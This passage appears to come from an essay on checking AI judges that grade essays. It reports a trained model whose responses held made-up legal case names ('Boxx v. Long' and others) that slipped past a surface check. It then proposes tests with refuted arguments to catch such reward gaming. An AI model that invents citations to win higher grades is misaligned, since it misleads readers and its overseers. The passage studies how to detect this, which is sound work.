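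Citations, quotations and summaries need to be checked against the original texts. *Better Call Reward* reports 12 case names extracted from the trained model's responses, all of which passed a test of whether they looked like case names. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. Another name, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The extraction program had also shortened some names, so "Shoe v. Washington" was probably a correct reference to *International Shoe*. The names alone don't show which references are correct, so someone has to look up the full citations. A quotation from Kant has to be looked up too. Checking a summary of Kant's view takes more work, because someone has to read the passage and decide whether the summary is fair.

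Arguments that were later refuted come closest to the situation a developer cares about, because they once looked good to their readers. In September 2026, for instance, Benzmüller corrected an earlier report's mistaken claim that one theorem about Gödel's argument needs an extra assumption. A judge whose training ended before then can't have memorized the correction, so a developer can show it the earlier claim and see whether it objects. Such cases are scarce and mostly technical, because technical mistakes are the ones philosophers readily admit. A recent paper's purported refutation of compatibilism wouldn't work as an answer key, since it may itself be wrong.

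A developer could use these checks to rehearse detection on essays about free will, with the same judge that will later grade such essays for real. The developer would keep the checks out of training. If invalid steps and misquotations become more common as the grades rise, the developer can see which alarms went off and how early. An alarm that does well has been shown to work on the right subject and with the right judge, but not for errors in weighing considerations, which none of these checks can catch.
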